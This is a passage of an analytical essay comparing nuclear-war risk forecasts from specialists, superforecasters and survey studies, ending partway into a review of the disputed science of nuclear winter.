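Scoblic thought nuclear war came close to Knightian uncertainty, the economist Frank Knight's term for uncertainty that can't be expressed as probabilities. Life insurers can estimate risk from records of millions of deaths, but nobody has fought a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed state. Scoblic quoted James Acton, who had studied nuclear weapons for more than 15 years and believed in probabilistic forecasting, but said of nuclear use, "I can't even estimate the order of magnitude."

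Yagudin and Sempere replied that one can start with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events with little or no record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An event that has never happened still gets a probability above zero, which falls as the number of trials grows.

A comment on Scoblic's critique applied the rule to a list of 16 near misses. None of them led to a nuclear detonation, so the chance that the next one will is 1/18, or 5.6 percent. The 16 near misses happened in the 69 years from 1953 to 2022, so the chance of one in a given year is 17/71, or 24 percent. Multiplying the two gives about 1.3 percent a year. (The comment has 1.4 percent, because it used 5.8 percent for the first fraction.)

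The number of near misses barely affects this calculation. With 30 near misses instead of 16, each would look about half as dangerous, but they would happen nearly twice as often, so the answer would still be about 1.4 percent. Applying the rule directly to 69 years without a nuclear war also gives 1.4 percent. The calculation therefore can't settle what near misses imply about the risk of war. One reader of the Samotsvety forecast thought they made it hard to believe that the chance of war over the past 70 years had been below 50 percent. Another argued that so many near misses without a war suggest that none was very close.

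The rule's result is also higher than either side's estimate of a NATO-Russia exchange. The comment used a baseline about ten times lower, on the grounds that warning systems have improved and their operators have learned from past false alarms. Sempere halved the rule's result in his own model, noting that it "tends to overestimate stuff". These adjustments may be sensible, but they are judgements, and the tenfold one is larger than any single difference between the two chains.

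The same problem came up over escalation. Scoblic had treated 50 percent as a natural starting point for someone who knows nothing. Yagudin and Sempere answered that there were four possible outcomes: a one-off accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe, and a war that reached London. Someone who knew nothing would then give London 25 percent. Scoblic replied that one could just as well divide "contained in Ukraine" into one battlefield, one region and the whole country. That makes six outcomes and lowers London to 17 percent, almost the forecasters' own figure. The starting point depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and someone who knows nothing has no basis for choosing one division over another.

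*How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, an October 2022 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, rejects such numbers altogether. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. The commentary argues that nobody can judge which of these estimates is better, and that analysts should look for paths to war and make them less likely. It quotes RAND's Alain Enthoven telling an air force general, "I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Enthoven's remark is as much a reason to doubt a specialist's intuition as a forecaster's.

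Looking for paths to war is good advice, but officials can't work equally hard on all of them, so they need at least a rough idea of which is most likely. Scoblic's method is a reasonable compromise because it treats conventional war, which has some historical precedent, and nuclear escalation, which has almost none, as separate steps. But if the uncertainty about escalation is as deep as he says, his estimate of 65 percent is no better founded than the forecasters' 18 percent.

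### The spread among the forecasters

The forecasters' estimates differed from each other far more than their combined estimate differed from Scoblic's. In March they ranged from 0.0001 micromorts, or one in ten billion, to 112.5. Combining all of them gave 3.1 micromorts. The published estimate was 24 because it excluded the highest and lowest answers, which alone raised it nearly eightfold. Excluding them was a reasonable way to stop one extremely low forecast from determining the result, but it changed the estimate more than the disagreement about escalation did.

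Leaving out the highest and lowest forecasts can also discard a correction. Sempere had given London only a 5 percent chance of being a victim of a wider nuclear war, partly because he thought defences might intercept the missile. A reader explained that London has no such defence. Sempere raised his figure to between 8 and 10 percent, but the group's answer didn't change, because it had already dropped his estimate as the lowest.

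Another reader guessed that the forecast was 10 to 100 times too low. The group offered to bet $15,000 against $1,000 that the higher end was wrong. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, took the criticism more seriously. He eventually gave a 10 percent chance that the estimate was 10 times too low and a 0.5 percent chance that it was 100 times too low. He concluded that his estimate should roughly double, since even a small chance of a very large error can matter a lot when the original number is tiny.

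In its October update, Samotsvety (2022) used a new chain that began with Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The seven forecasters put the chance of that happening within a month at between 0.1 and 27 percent. They disagreed even more about whether London would be hit within a month of nuclear war spreading to NATO. Their answers ranged from 0.2 to 99.85 percent, and both Scoblic's 65 percent and the original 18 percent fall well inside that range. One forecaster was worried about the later steps because nobody knows how people would behave after someone had broken the taboo on nuclear use.

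The combined chain gave a 0.02 percent chance of a nuclear strike on London. The forecasters' direct estimate for October was higher, at 0.066 percent, even though the chain allowed more time for the war to spread. A reader of the Samotsvety update tested each person's answers for consistency, and only three of the seven passed every check. Multiplying out those three people's answers gives 0.05, 0.18 and 1.6 percent, all higher than the group's figure. Three people are too few to prove much, and consistent answers can still be wrong, but a group that kept only its consistent members would have published a higher forecast. The forecasters said that some inconsistency came from working quickly, and that their method of combining answers had limited its effect.

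Each side also misquoted the other. In a CNN article that June, Scoblic and Mandel (2022) reported that the group gave London a 0.8 percent chance of a nuclear strike before February 2023. Samotsvety's *Media mentions* points out that this was the group's yearly figure for any deadly nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. Its yearly figure for London was about 0.14 percent. In October the group reported that Scoblic had put the chance of a nuclear exchange within a month at 5 percent, but his 5 percent was for a conventional war within a year. This error made his estimate of the monthly risk to London look almost 50 times higher than it was.

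Scoblic had also revised his estimates. He and David Mandel, a cognitive psychologist, kept the 5 percent for conventional war but deliberately assumed nearly the worst about the next step, a 95 percent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons. In March, Scoblic had put the chance of the war turning nuclear at 25 percent. They then put the chance of escalation to NATO cities at 50 percent, for an overall probability of 2.4 percent.

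### Micromorts and the decision to leave

The forecasters converted 24 micromorts into about ten hours of lost life, for someone with 50 years left to live. Forecasting Newsletter's *Nuclear Risk Forecasts* (2022) added that this was about 6 percent of a month's productive time. Scoblic objected that such units trivialise the apocalypse, "equating it with the cost of taking a brief nap every day". He was almost certain that policymakers would ignore a forecast in this form, and warned that if they accepted it, they might decide that so small a risk needed no attention.

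A reader defended the units because they had been useful for advising friends and family, who could compare the hours at risk with the cost of renting somewhere else for a month. That defence is fair for personal decisions, but the micromort figure covers only one resident's risk of death and is lowered by the chance of leaving in time. A government should care more about the earlier steps in the forecast, which estimate the chance of a nuclear war or the loss of a city, and about consequences that a count of lost hours leaves out.

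On Scoblic's figures, a month in London would shorten life expectancy by almost a week, which makes the choice between staying and leaving closer. Yet he lived a few blocks from the White House and wasn't leaving. He also said he would happily attend a conference in London. He expected conventional fighting to come first and give people time to leave. In October the forecasters adopted a similar rule with a different trigger, recommending leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

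### Why the peace since then doesn't settle it

In *Ukraine Post #8*, the blogger Zvi gave an estimate between the two. He warned that looking back and saying "I was right" would be meaningless, and the arithmetic supports this. NATO and Russia have not fought a nuclear war in the 57 months since March 2022. The chance of that would have been about 96 percent if the forecasters' yearly risk had applied throughout, and about 94 percent if Scoblic's had. Someone who thought the two forecasts equally credible at the start should now favour the lower one by about 50.5 to 49.5.

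The two sides were further apart on London, but waiting to see who is right doesn't help much there either. At their monthly rates, London would have to go about 345 years without a nuclear strike before the evidence favoured the forecasters by ten to one. Even that would not show who was right about escalation. The forecasters' 18 percent and Scoblic's 65 percent are both estimates of the chance of escalation after a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia, so years without such an exchange don't test them.

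Some of the other steps can be checked against events. In October 2022 the forecasters put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16 percent. Sempere regretted dismissing a former senior American official who had said 20 percent by the end of that year. Russia did not use one, but the forecasters and the official had both thought that outcome more likely. Judging who forecasts better takes many such questions, which is why researchers have compared specialists and generalists on larger sets of them.

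## What tests of specialists and generalists have found

Few nuclear forecasts are old and precise enough to score. Philip Tetlock collected some in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to a larger study of political experts. He asked people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of those periods ended in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues compared the answers with what happened.

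### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues classed them as proliferation specialists if they said much of their career had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. Four qualified in 1988 and eleven in 1997, when specialists also had to have written on the subject. The rest were well-educated generalists. In each year the forecasters judged 21 candidates, most of them countries that had a weapons programme, had abandoned one, or could plausibly start one. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible changes to national borders, through secession, war or negotiation. Nine of these forecasters had written about such disputes and counted as specialists on borders.

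Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Average 25-year forecast for countries that became declared nuclear powers | 72% | 52% |
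| Average 25-year forecast for candidates that did not | 9% | 13% |
| Proliferation forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% |
| Borders: average Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Average 25-year forecast for borders that changed | 37% | 41% |
| Border forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 24% | 27% |

India and Pakistan became declared nuclear powers in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. The specialists gave these three countries higher probabilities than the generalists did, and gave the other countries lower ones. The effect size was 0.40, meaning the average gap between the two groups' scores was four-tenths of the standard deviation of that gap across questions. On questions about borders, the effect size was 0.08 in the generalists' favour, too small to distinguish from chance.

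When proliferation specialists called proliferation more likely than not, they were wrong about half as often as generalists. This lower rate of false alarms is the most surprising result, because Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger to make their field look important. Specialists also missed fewer real cases. When they put the chance of proliferation below 50 percent, they were wrong 2 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for generalists.

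Specialist knowledge may have helped more in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons than in forecasting border changes because the causes of nuclear proliferation are better understood. A country needs years of work and particular materials to build a bomb, and the engineering is the same everywhere. Nobody has an equally good account of what makes a province secede. One specialist wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and worried most about South Asia and North Korea. Other specialists' forecasts followed the same pattern, but the generalists' did not.

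Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The forecasters rushed through the proliferation questions in about an hour. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought a risk was 3 percent had to answer zero. Zero made up 65 percent of all answers. The effect size comes from 126 comparisons, but these overlap because each candidate country appears for three periods that start in the same year. Only three countries went nuclear, so every correct prediction of a new nuclear power concerns one of them. The specialists' advantage remained when Tetlock and colleagues counted only those three, which is evidence against the objection that the specialists did well merely by ruling out Sweden and Brazil.

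### Rescoring the forecasts for other histories

A forecaster can be right by luck, so Tetlock and colleagues also scored the forecasts against histories that didn't happen. They asked colleagues which countries might have ended up with a different nuclear status by 2022, and only a different outcome for Iran seemed at least moderately plausible. If Iran had acquired the bomb after 2008, the specialists' advantage would have grown slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had acquired it too, everyone's scores would have been much worse, but the specialists would still have led by 0.36.

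Their advantage disappeared when Tetlock and colleagues imagined a nuclear war. In 1997 the researchers had also asked how likely someone was to use a nuclear weapon in combat. These were the average answers.

| Period from 1997 | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war had broken out by 2022, so the specialists have the better scores so far. If one had broken out by 2007, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. To score well on proliferation, the specialists had to give high probabilities to some countries and low ones to others, but nuclear war was a single question whose answer was no, so anyone who gave a lower probability automatically did better. The same applies to the finding that people who considered deterrence robust and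 saw fewer close calls in the Cold War were better at forecasting nuclear war, because they had given lower probabilities.

The specialists' answers are more consistent across time periods than the generalists'. A 5 percent risk every ten years compounds to 12 percent over 25 years and 40 percent over a century, close to what the specialists said. The generalists' 13 percent per decade would compound to 75 percent over a century, far above the 42 percent they gave. The specialists' figures work out at about half a percent a year, the same as Joan Rohlfing's estimate in 2021. Consistency helps when comparing risks over different periods, but consistent estimates can still be far too high or too low.

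### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock works with, ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in various subjects. Participants forecast individually, then worked in teams and exchanged arguments to try to change each other's minds. The institute defined a nuclear catastrophe as one that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecast after the discussions, along with answers from a separate survey of college graduates.

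| Group | People | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear specialists | 13 | 8% | 0.55% |
| Specialists in existential risk generally | 14–15 | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| Specialists in other subjects | 44–45 | 8% | 0.19% |
| College graduates | 478 | 10% | 2% |

The nuclear specialists thought a catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction more than seven times as likely. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate suggests that the superforecasters gave a catastrophe roughly a 2 percent chance of ending in extinction, and the specialists roughly 7 percent. The institute suspects that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

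Knowledge of nuclear weapons can't explain the difference on catastrophe, though, because specialists in other subjects also gave a median of 8 percent, and they had no more nuclear training than the superforecasters. The superforecasters probably gave lower numbers because of something particular to them, such as a habit of starting from how rarely things happen. But there were only 13 nuclear specialists, so the two groups of specialists could have matched by chance.

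The teams' written arguments show that such habits could have affected the forecasts a great deal. Most forecasters started from a base rate of zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far too small to count as catastrophes under the institute's definition. Others counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave them one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Some forecasters listed near misses and guessed how likely each had been to end in war, which teams acknowledged was also subjective.

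Superforecasters expected more warheads and more nuclear-armed countries than the specialists did, but less use of nuclear weapons. Only four nuclear specialists answered the question about near-term use, so this contrast is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

80,000 Hours puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 10,000. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction is about seven times as high, and the nuclear specialists' is 55 times as high. An effective altruist who ranks nuclear war low because of its small existential risk would therefore find little support for that number in either group's forecasts.

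### Thirty-eight settled questions

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists in their own subjects were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of tournament participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

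The two groups earned their similar scores in different ways. Specialists expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for green technology. They gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to four milestones that AI systems went on to reach, while superforecasters gave 9.7 percent. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the specialists' median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. A nuclear specialist's higher estimate of the risk of war could likewise be more or less accurate than a superforecaster's.

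Individual forecasters in both groups also lost to two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. They would not help identify the year a long peace ends. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than the difference between superforecasters and specialists. AI forecasters now nearly match professional ones on short-range questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in spring 2025.

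The institute found no link between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and how worried they were about catastrophe by 2100. It had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. This weakens the common argument that superforecasters' low estimates deserve extra weight because of their record, since that record consists of short-range questions. The result doesn't favor the specialists either, because their short-range record in the tournament was no better.

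The question about near-term nuclear use is weak evidence on whether specialists or generalists forecast better, because it covers a single rare event. The median forecast that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024 was 1.5 percent among superforecasters and 2 percent among the four nuclear specialists. No such attack happened, so those forecasts earn Brier scores of about 0.0002 and 0.0004, which are both nearly perfect and differ negligibly.

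### A larger survey of nuclear specialists

Thirteen specialists are too few to represent the nuclear field. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110, along with 41 superforecasters. Specialists needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The researchers interviewed senior specialists to find out what they disagreed about, then ran two surveys between March and August 2024. The typical participant spent nine hours on the surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

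Williams and colleagues asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045, the centenary of the Hiroshima bombing. The median specialist said 5 percent and the median superforecaster said 1 percent. The estimate from a sample of 401 members of the public was 10 percent.

Specialists disagreed with each other even more than with the superforecasters. The middle half of their estimates ran from 1 to 18.5 percent, so about a quarter of them gave the typical superforecaster's estimate or lower. Years of experience made no significant difference. Specialists in government tended to give lower estimates and those in advocacy groups higher ones, but there were too few of them to be sure.

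Differences of opinion don't easily explain the fivefold gap between specialists and superforecasters. Williams and colleagues asked both groups whether deterrence is fragile, whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation, whether total disarmament is a good aim, and whether nuclear energy helps nuclear weapons spread. The groups gave similar answers to all four questions. People who fear nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of preventing it, which would raise the specialists' estimates without making them more accurate. Superforecasters may have learned to give low estimates on questions where the event usually doesn't happen. The survey data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

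The groups agreed much more closely on how a single event would change the risk. Both thought that fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people would roughly triple the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. If Iran acquired nuclear weapons, the typical specialist would raise the estimate by half and the typical superforecaster by a fifth.

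Other events that people in the field often argue about made no difference to the median forecast. These included an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first, another North Korean nuclear test, and missile submarines becoming easier to detect. An accidental detonation didn't change it either, partly because some participants thought it would shock governments into being more careful.

### Six policies and what they might achieve

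Jeffrey Lewis had told 80,000 Hours that people in his field seldom explain how much their proposals would reduce the danger. Williams and colleagues asked exactly this about six policies:

- a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states in a crisis
- "failsafe reviews", in which each of these states looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident or mistake, and plans how to prevent them
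- a joint assessment by the five officially recognised nuclear powers of the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, with a moratorium on high-risk uses
- ratification of the nuclear test ban by every nuclear-armed state
- an end to the American president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike
- a treaty to stop making material for bombs, signed by the five recognised powers, India and Pakistan

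Participants estimated how much each policy would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by 2045. They also estimated how likely governments were to adopt it, and how likely adoption would be if a nonprofit had $500 million to promote it. The table shows the medians.

| Policy | Cut in risk: specialists | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption, without and with $500 million: specialists | Chance of adoption, without and with $500 million: superforecasters |
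|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |
| AI risk assessment and moratorium | 20% | 7% | 20%, 30% | 9%, 12% |
| Test ban ratified | 10% | 5% | 6.5%, 10% | 5%, 7% |
| End of sole authority | 10% | 3% | 10%, 20% | 4%, 5% |
| Treaty on bomb material | 9% | 3% | 5%, 6.5% | 5%, 9% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | | |

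The superforecasters were less hopeful about every policy, but both groups ranked the network first and the failsafe reviews second among the six policies for funding. Someone who has already decided to spend money on nuclear risk could therefore get similar advice from either group. The most experienced specialists were also more doubtful that the policies would help much.

Whether to rely on specialists or superforecasters matters far more to someone comparing nuclear war with pandemics. The median specialist thought the communications network would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points, and the median superforecaster thought 0.1. The benefit of a $500 million grant is the reduction in risk multiplied by how much the grant would raise the chance of adoption. The grant would have about a 1 in 1,200 chance of preventing a catastrophe on the specialists' numbers, and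 about a 1 in 12,500 chance on the superforecasters'.

This arithmetic is rough, because multiplying medians doesn't give a typical participant's answer. Williams and colleagues also warn against using their results to calculate cost-effectiveness. A nuclear war could kill many more than 10 million people, and much of a policy's value may come from preventing the worst wars. Still, a tenfold difference is large enough to change how a donor ranks the grant against one for vaccines.

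Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the list of policies leans towards restraint, while some people in the field think stronger arsenals would make war less likely. Their specialists came mostly from universities and think tanks. A quarter were born in the United States and 15 percent in Pakistan, but very few had direct experience of Russia, China or the Koreas, where several of the wars in question would begin.

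People can still reason incoherently when they answer in numbers. Fifty of the 151 participants gave at least one answer that contradicted their other answers or their written explanation, for example by saying the risk would fall both if an event happened and if it didn't. The researchers dropped these answers, which made up less than 5 percent of the total.

Nobody can score the main forecast before 2045, so Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict what the median specialist would say. People who are good at this have sometimes proved to be good forecasters of real events. Superforecasters were better at guessing the specialists' estimate of the probability of a nuclear catastrophe, but specialists were better at guessing their colleagues' forecasts of events before 2030. Among specialists, the third who were worst at guessing the catastrophe estimate had a median forecast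 of 25 percent, compared with 2 percent for the best third. This is probably because people assume others think as they do. The result therefore shows that the most worried specialists misjudge their colleagues, but it is little evidence of whether they misjudge the danger.

### Escalation, one step at a time

Peter Scoblic and the London forecasters disagreed about whether a nuclear war would stay limited once it had begun, and asking for a single number by 2045 hides that step. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which this Washington think tank asked about each step separately. The workshops, held in 2024, covered North Korea, Russia and China. Each brought together 12 to 14 nuclear specialists, regional specialists, forecasters and others, for a total of 36 people. Lewis and Scoblic are both listed as participants.

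Every workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. The organisers defined five thresholds that a crisis might then cross:

1. another 100 people die
2. the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
3. the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region
4. the United States uses one
5. the adversary uses one against an American state

Participants estimated the chance of moving from each threshold to the next, and could add the chance of skipping some. They discussed how each step might happen, but kept their estimates private so that nobody would copy them. "Use" included any nuclear explosion outside a country's own territory, even a test over the open sea.

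The answers varied enormously. In one of the China crises, the highest and lowest estimates of the chance of reaching the last threshold were twenty orders of magnitude apart. If that crisis happened once every second, the average wait for an attack on an American state would be about eleven seconds by one participant's estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Part of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10 percent chance gets 1 in 100,000 for the whole chain, while someone who gives each step 1 percent gets 1 in 10 billion. The difference between probabilities this small means little, since both people think the event will practically never happen. But the Carnegie researchers argue that 10 percent and 1 percent are meaningfully different forecasts for a single step, so multiplying doesn't fully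 account for the disagreement.

The participants were also surer of how a crisis would unfold than they sounded. In discussion, most of them stressed how hard this was to predict. Yet their numbers implied a 70 to 75 percent chance that an all-out war would come about by the route they considered most likely, out of sixteen possible routes. In each crisis, participants favoured at least five different routes. For one North Korean crisis, one person was almost certain that an all-out war would begin with a direct jump to an attack on an American state, and another was certain that the path to it would cross every threshold in turn.

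In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought a nuclear war was more likely to stop after the adversary's first regional use than to go on to American use, and more likely to end with American use than with an attack on an American state. Their answers seem closer to the London forecasters' than to Scoblic's 65 percent chance that London would be hit once a nuclear exchange had begun, but Scoblic was considering a much more dangerous situation, in which the exchange had already killed someone. The workshops counted a warning shot as use, and most participants thought nuclear use would most likely begin with a test or demonstration.

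The Carnegie researchers found no relationship between people's expertise and their estimates, but the estimates varied so widely that they could have missed even a big difference between specialists and forecasters. In the discussions, however, nuclear specialists mostly expected a crisis to run its course quickly, and some said that a one-year limit would hardly change their estimates. Forecasters mostly expected events to unfold more slowly and would have lowered their estimates with that limit.

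The organisers used each participant's estimates to calculate which step that person should most want to prevent, then asked for a practical way to make it less likely. It was usually a late step, such as the one from regional nuclear use to American use. Participants often struggled to answer, and mostly recommended what they would probably have recommended without the estimates. An adversary putting its nuclear forces on alert also stood out as an important earlier step. The estimates implied that if this happened at all, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance that it would happen before another 100 people had died. The Carnegie researchers therefore think that discouraging early alerts deserves more attention than it gets.

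The Carnegie researchers point out some flaws in their design. Each workshop dealt with a different country, so they couldn't tell whether the results differed because of the country or the participants. Some participants had never used conditional probabilities and struggled with them even after practice. The organisers required only the step-by-step estimates, which may have encouraged participants to think that a war would cross the thresholds in order.

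### Where specialist knowledge helps

Proliferation is the only one of these subjects on which specialists clearly forecast better than generalists. Countries have tried to build the bomb many times, with different results, so specialists could learn what separates successful attempts from failed ones. An attempt also takes years and leaves evidence, which specialists follow more closely than other people do. Escalation between nuclear powers has neither feature. Specialists have no similar record of successes and failures to study, and even the Cuban missile crisis, which they can study in detail, ended without anyone firing a nuclear weapon.

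Specialists are therefore a sensible first source on whether a country is close to a bomb, what a weapon can do, or how long it takes to arm a bomber. Their estimates of whether a war would stay limited deserve less deference, as do those of superforecasters. On the first set of questions, averaging many forecasts is usually better than choosing the best forecaster. Averaging works less well when people disagree as much as they did in the Carnegie workshops, because the result then depends mostly on the method of averaging. The Carnegie researchers recommend giving decision-makers the whole range of estimates instead of a single figure.

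As with the London forecasts, waiting won't settle who is right. If the world reaches 2045 without a catastrophe, someone who started out giving equal credence to the specialists' 5 percent and the superforecasters' 1 percent should favour the superforecasters by only 51 to 49. If a catastrophe happens, the specialists will look five times as credible as the superforecasters, but that evidence will come too late to be of much use in preventing it.

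Some of the events that could lead to such a war will provide better tests. Participants in the 2024 survey also forecast what would happen before 2030, and their most useful disagreement for this purpose was about India and Pakistan. The median specialist gave a 20 percent chance of fighting between the two countries that kills more than 500 people in a year, and the median superforecaster gave 6.5 percent. Enough such results could show whether nuclear specialists are better at foreseeing the conflicts that might turn nuclear, but not who is right about the chance that a conventional war becomes a nuclear one.

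## Nuclear winter: judging a contested science from outside

Much of the disagreement about extinction risk in the 2022 forecasting tournament was about nuclear winter. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would. An outsider can't resolve this by deferring to specialists, because they disagree too, and none of them specializes in every step from a burning city to a failed harvest.

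### From a burning city to a failed harvest

Nuclear explosions start fires, whose smoke contains soot, or black carbon. Rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, can stay there for years. It absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot higher. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the surface cools. Crops could then fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

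Congress asked for a review of this science, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review committee did no modelling of its own and didn't say which studies were right, but it set out the steps and who works on each, roughly as follows.

| Step | What researchers need to know | Who studies it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | How many weapons explode, how powerful they are, and where | Military and intelligence analysts |
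| Fire | What burns, and over how large an area | Weapon-effects modellers, fire scientists and engineers |
| Soot | How much soot each kilogram of fuel produces | Fire-emissions researchers |
| Lofting | How much soot reaches the stratosphere | Modellers who simulate fire and atmosphere together |
| Cooling | How much darker, colder and drier the surface gets | Climate modellers |
| Crop loss | How far harvests fall | Agricultural modellers |
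| Famine | Whether people can store, trade or replace food | Food-system and economic modellers |

The committee found the most uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in the last steps of the chain, which depend on human behaviour. Researchers mostly agree about the middle steps. Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that they expect substantial global cooling if a lot of smoke rises high enough, but disagree about whether it would.

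Estimating the soot from a fire means multiplying the area burned, the fuel per square metre, the share of the fuel that burns, and the soot produced per kilogram burned. According to the National Academies, the Hiroshima fire covered about 11.65 square kilometres, with an estimated 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Burning buildings produce about 7.7 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. If all the fuel burned, a hundred such fires would produce about 350,000 tonnes of soot.

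Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Owen Toon of the University of Colorado, who lead the best-known group in this field, expect about 5 million tonnes of soot from a hundred bombs of that size in a war between India and Pakistan. Part of the difference is that Toon's group has used 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. Most of the rest comes from their estimate of how much fuel a city contains. They base it on population, at about 11 tonnes per person, so a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre would have 220 kilograms per square metre. Hamburg had 146 to 195 when it burned in 1943. Population is a rough guide, since a study of Washington found between 3 and 38 tonnes per person depending on the type of district.

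### Rutgers and Los Alamos

Xia and colleagues (2022), including Robock and Toon, made the most alarming recent estimate, that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill about five billion people. But their crop models start from a given amount of soot in the stratosphere, for which they relied on their group's earlier work. If that work overstates the soot, the estimate could be far too high even if the crop models are right.

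A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, examined the earlier steps in 2018. They simulated the blast and fire from a small nuclear weapon, then applied the result to a hundred explosions in India and Pakistan. Their worst case produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, fairly close to the Rutgers figure. But the National Academies point out that the team deliberately assumed all the carbon in the burned fuel turned into soot, which is 50 times the rate Toon's group used. With measured rates, the effect on the climate would probably have been too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

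The Los Alamos team also found that much less of the soot rose high into the atmosphere. About a quarter rose above 12 kilometres in the worst case, and about 6 percent in more typical runs, according to *Nuclear Winter* (2022), an article on bean's blog Naval Gazing.

Robock's group replied that Los Alamos had modelled an area with too few people, and therefore too little fuel, to produce a firestorm. In a firestorm, many fires merge, draw in air from all sides and send up a single column of smoke. The Los Alamos team then tried denser fuel. Quadrupling the fuel only doubled the soot, and 72 times as much fuel raised it sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. The share of soot reaching the stratosphere stayed at around 6 percent.

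This exchange didn't settle the matter. Modellers at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that weak fires had a negligible effect on the climate, but that the effect grew as fires became more intense. Their result doesn't fully support either side, and it makes the amount of fuel in the target cities even more important.

In 1965, fire researchers proposed conditions for a firestorm, including at least 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings burning at once, and light winds. American cities average only 14 to 21 kilograms, though industrial districts average 44. The National Academies committee knew of no climate study that had applied these conditions. Many studies assume that every explosion starts a mass fire, which the committee considered unlikely. But smoke from recent wildfires has reached the stratosphere without a firestorm,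 so a nuclear winter can't be ruled out even if cities don't meet these conditions.

### Checking the factor of 50

Bean told the EA Forum that one input to the climate models was too high "by, conservatively, a factor of 50". The figure comes from the blog article, which criticises a 2008 paper by Toon, Robock and Richard Turco. They had estimated that 4,400 warheads would produce about 180 million tonnes of soot. Bean listed six overestimates and multiplied them together to get the factor of 50.

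| Bean's objection | Bean's factor | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Too many warheads | 1.5 | Plausible: the National Academies' largest scenario uses 2,000 |
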